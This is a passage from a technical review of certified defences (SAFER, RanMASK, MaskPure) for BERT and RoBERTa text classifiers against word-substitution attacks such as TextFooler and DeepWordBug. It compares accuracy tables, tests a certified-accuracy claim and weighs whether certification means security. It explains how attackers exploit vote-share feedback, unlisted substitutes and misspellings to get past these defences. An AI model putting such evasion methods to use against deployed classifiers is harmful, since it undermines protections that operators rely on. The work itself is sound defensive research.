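| Zeng and colleagues, AG News, BERT, majority vote | 5.6 / 78.6 | 16.3 / 63.4 | 16.6 / 78.4 |
| Zeng and colleagues, AG News, BERT, averaged scores | 5.6 / 26.1 | 16.3 / 29.0 | 16.6 / 31.9 |
| Hoang and colleagues, AG News, BERT | 36.8 / 46.7 | 46.5 / 51.4 | 35.2 / 43.3 |
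| Hoang and colleagues, AG News, RoBERTa | 41.0 / 50.3 | 47.3 / 53.2 | 38.4 / 47.7 |
| Hoang and colleagues, IMDB, BERT | 11.9 / 50.5 | 8.9 / 43.1 | 9.2 / 46.1 |
| Hoang and colleagues, IMDB, RoBERTa | 11.4 / 63.6 | 8.2 / 54.1 | 6.9 / 62.3 |

SAFER helped in every case, although its theorem covers few of these attacks. The attacks still lowered its accuracy considerably from the 92% to 95% it reached on clean text. In all six rows the improvement was smallest against BERT-Attack, whose substitutes are the least likely to appear in a fixed synonym list. The attacks differ in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence that the list explains the difference.

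The first two rows differ only in how SAFER combined the copies. In the second, it averaged the network's raw scores instead of counting votes, and its proof doesn't cover averaging. Zeng and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the feedback the attacker receives. SAFER's copies nearly always agree, so the vote share stays close to 100% whichever word TextFooler deletes, and the attack can't identify which words matter.

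The classifier may therefore be weaker than the 78.6% suggests. An attack that changes several words at once, or that uses only the labels, could do more harm. RanMASK had this problem when only 5% of the words were hidden. It scored 68.6% under TextFooler by majority vote but 13.2% with averaged scores, and it could certify almost no changes. Zeng and colleagues consider voting useful in deployed systems but recommend averaged scores for comparing defences in research.

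Another reason they give for calling their comparison with SAFER unfair is that SAFER uses the same synonym table as TextFooler. The match is not exact, because the two published methods build their lists from similar word vectors but by different rules. Gietz and Kalita agree that the comparison is unfair. They rate SAFER's performance as very strong but say it benefits from a synonym table and so from knowledge of the attack.

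This objection applies more to the TextFooler results than to the one SAFER score that Gietz and Kalita list. That score is 78.4% against DeepWordBug, the same figure that Zeng and colleagues report. DeepWordBug misspells words, and a table of synonyms gives no obvious advantage against misspellings. How the copies' outputs are combined seems to matter more. Gietz and Kalita's own method, MaskPure, scored 68.9% against DeepWordBug when it averaged the scores and 87.8% when it gave the winning label a confidence of 100%, which left the attacker almost no information.

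Whether masking (RanMASK) or synonym substitution (SAFER) resists attacks better depends on the texts. When Hoang and colleagues tested both with BERT under TextFooler attacks, RanMASK scored higher than SAFER on AG News (54.6% to 46.7%) but lower on IMDB (35.8% to 50.5%).

### Checking the 87.35% claim

Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of the IMDB reviews, so they reason that their method's accuracy under TextFooler must be at least that high, compared with 20.1% for ordinary BERT.

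The reasoning is correct if TextFooler takes its replacements only from the sets S_x, and perhaps it was run that way. But TextFooler normally picks words by its own rules, so accuracy can fall below the supposed minimum without contradicting the proof. Hoang and colleagues measured 50.5% for SAFER with BERT on IMDB, about 37 points below that minimum. The number of changed words can't explain the difference, because the certificates allowed every word to change and this attack changed at most 10%.

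Words outside the synonym lists are the most obvious explanation for TextFooler's success against SAFER, but voting over too few copies may also have contributed. SAFER took 1,772 seconds to label the IMDB test set and ordinary BERT took 75, which suggests roughly 24 copies per prediction. If the classifier labels 70% of all possible copies of an attacked review correctly, a vote over 24 random copies still returns the wrong label about 1% of the time. Over 100 such votes, the chance of at least one wrong result is about two in three. TextFooler stops at the first success, and it sent an average of 1,262 queries per review to this version of SAFER.

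Their version may also have had a lower certified accuracy than the original, as the reruns by Zhang and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues did, so the 50.5% doesn't show that any certificate was false. It does show that accuracy can fall below 87.35% under TextFooler as researchers usually run it.

### How many substitutes are synonyms

A low score under attack may also mean that the attack changed the text's meaning. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 4,140 news stories that PWWS had altered to fool BERT. PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet, which lists separate synonyms for each sense of a word. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" is a synonym for the intended sense of "recommend", but "urge" is a synonym for a different sense, as in recommending that someone stay at home.

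Chiang and Lee used a program to identify the sense of each original word, then looked up the replacement in WordNet. Of 26,600 replacements, only about 20% were synonyms in that sense. Another 75.4% were synonyms in a different sense, and about 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as a verb in another tense.

They then looked at the candidates that other attacks choose from. For each word that TextFooler had replaced in a set of news stories, they collected 30 candidates using each of three methods. The table gives the average number of candidates of each type.

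| Source of the 30 candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, other sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest counter-fitted GloVe vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, with the word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, with the word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Attack programs filter their candidate substitutions, but Chiang and Lee found that the filters miss most of the bad ones. They measured how well cosine similarity separates synonyms in the right sense from other words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.980 at separating them from antonyms but only 0.627 at separating them from synonyms in the wrong sense. For other forms of the same word it scored 0.433, because those forms tend to be closer to the original word than real synonyms are.

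Filters that compare whole passages did no better. After ten words were replaced with random common words, the similarity score was still roughly 0.80 or higher, and attacks often set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower.

WordNet is a strict standard, so the large "none of these" group, which no human judged, may contain some acceptable substitutes. The program that identified word senses can also make mistakes. But the human ratings by Hauser and colleagues support the same conclusion.

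These figures don't measure SAFER's own list, which uses similar vectors but keeps only words with a similarity of at least 0.8. That threshold probably removes most unrelated words. It can't remove synonyms for a different sense of the word, because SAFER never checks a substitute against the sentence. The score of 0.433 suggests that a high threshold keeps many other forms of the same word, and substituting these often makes the sentence ungrammatical but rarely changes the label.

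Ye and colleagues expect every permitted sentence to mean the same as the original. When one doesn't, a certificate can guarantee a wrong label. Suppose the review "The acting is decent" deserves three stars, and the list allows "superb" in place of "decent". If the defender certifies three stars, the smoothed classifier is certain to give three stars to "The acting is superb" too. Certified accuracy counts the first review as a success and leaves out the mistake on the second.

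Merely awkward substitutes do less harm, but each one can still lower the overlap. A defender could remove them to get more certificates, but an attacker who doesn't mind awkward text could use them anyway.

### Certified and secure

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. They write mainly about images, where a certificate covers all changes below a certain size. A certificate gives a distance within which the label can't change, but it doesn't show whether the label is right or whether someone has already altered the input. They conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a deployed system can act on.

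With SAFER, if an attacker replaces one word in a negative review with an unlisted word and nearly all the randomly altered copies are then classified as positive, the defender may certify the wrong label. If the attacker uses only listed substitutions and the lists are symmetric, a successful attack can't be certified except by statistical error. Cullen and colleagues accept the general point that the label stays constant when an attacker is known to keep within the certified range.

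They also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing where an attack can't succeed, and they recommend limiting access to trusted users. Someone who learns that SAFER has certified a review can skip the listed synonyms and try misspellings instead. They worry more that organisations will hear "guarantee" and drop other protections, which would make certification a kind of security theatre.

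Cullen and colleagues present two answers that defenders could give. One is that any certified protection improves security, even if incomplete. The other is that researchers are building these methods for technical users and can deal with ease of use and wider adoption later. Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection has value but think the harm from misleading presentation could outweigh that value. They add that technical users also need to know the limits.

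The first answer is sound for SAFER as long as the defender keeps other protections in place. Its certificate rules out a very large set of attacks, which testing against a single attack program can't do. But the defender never sees the original sentence, so they can't check whether the attacker used only synonyms from the list.
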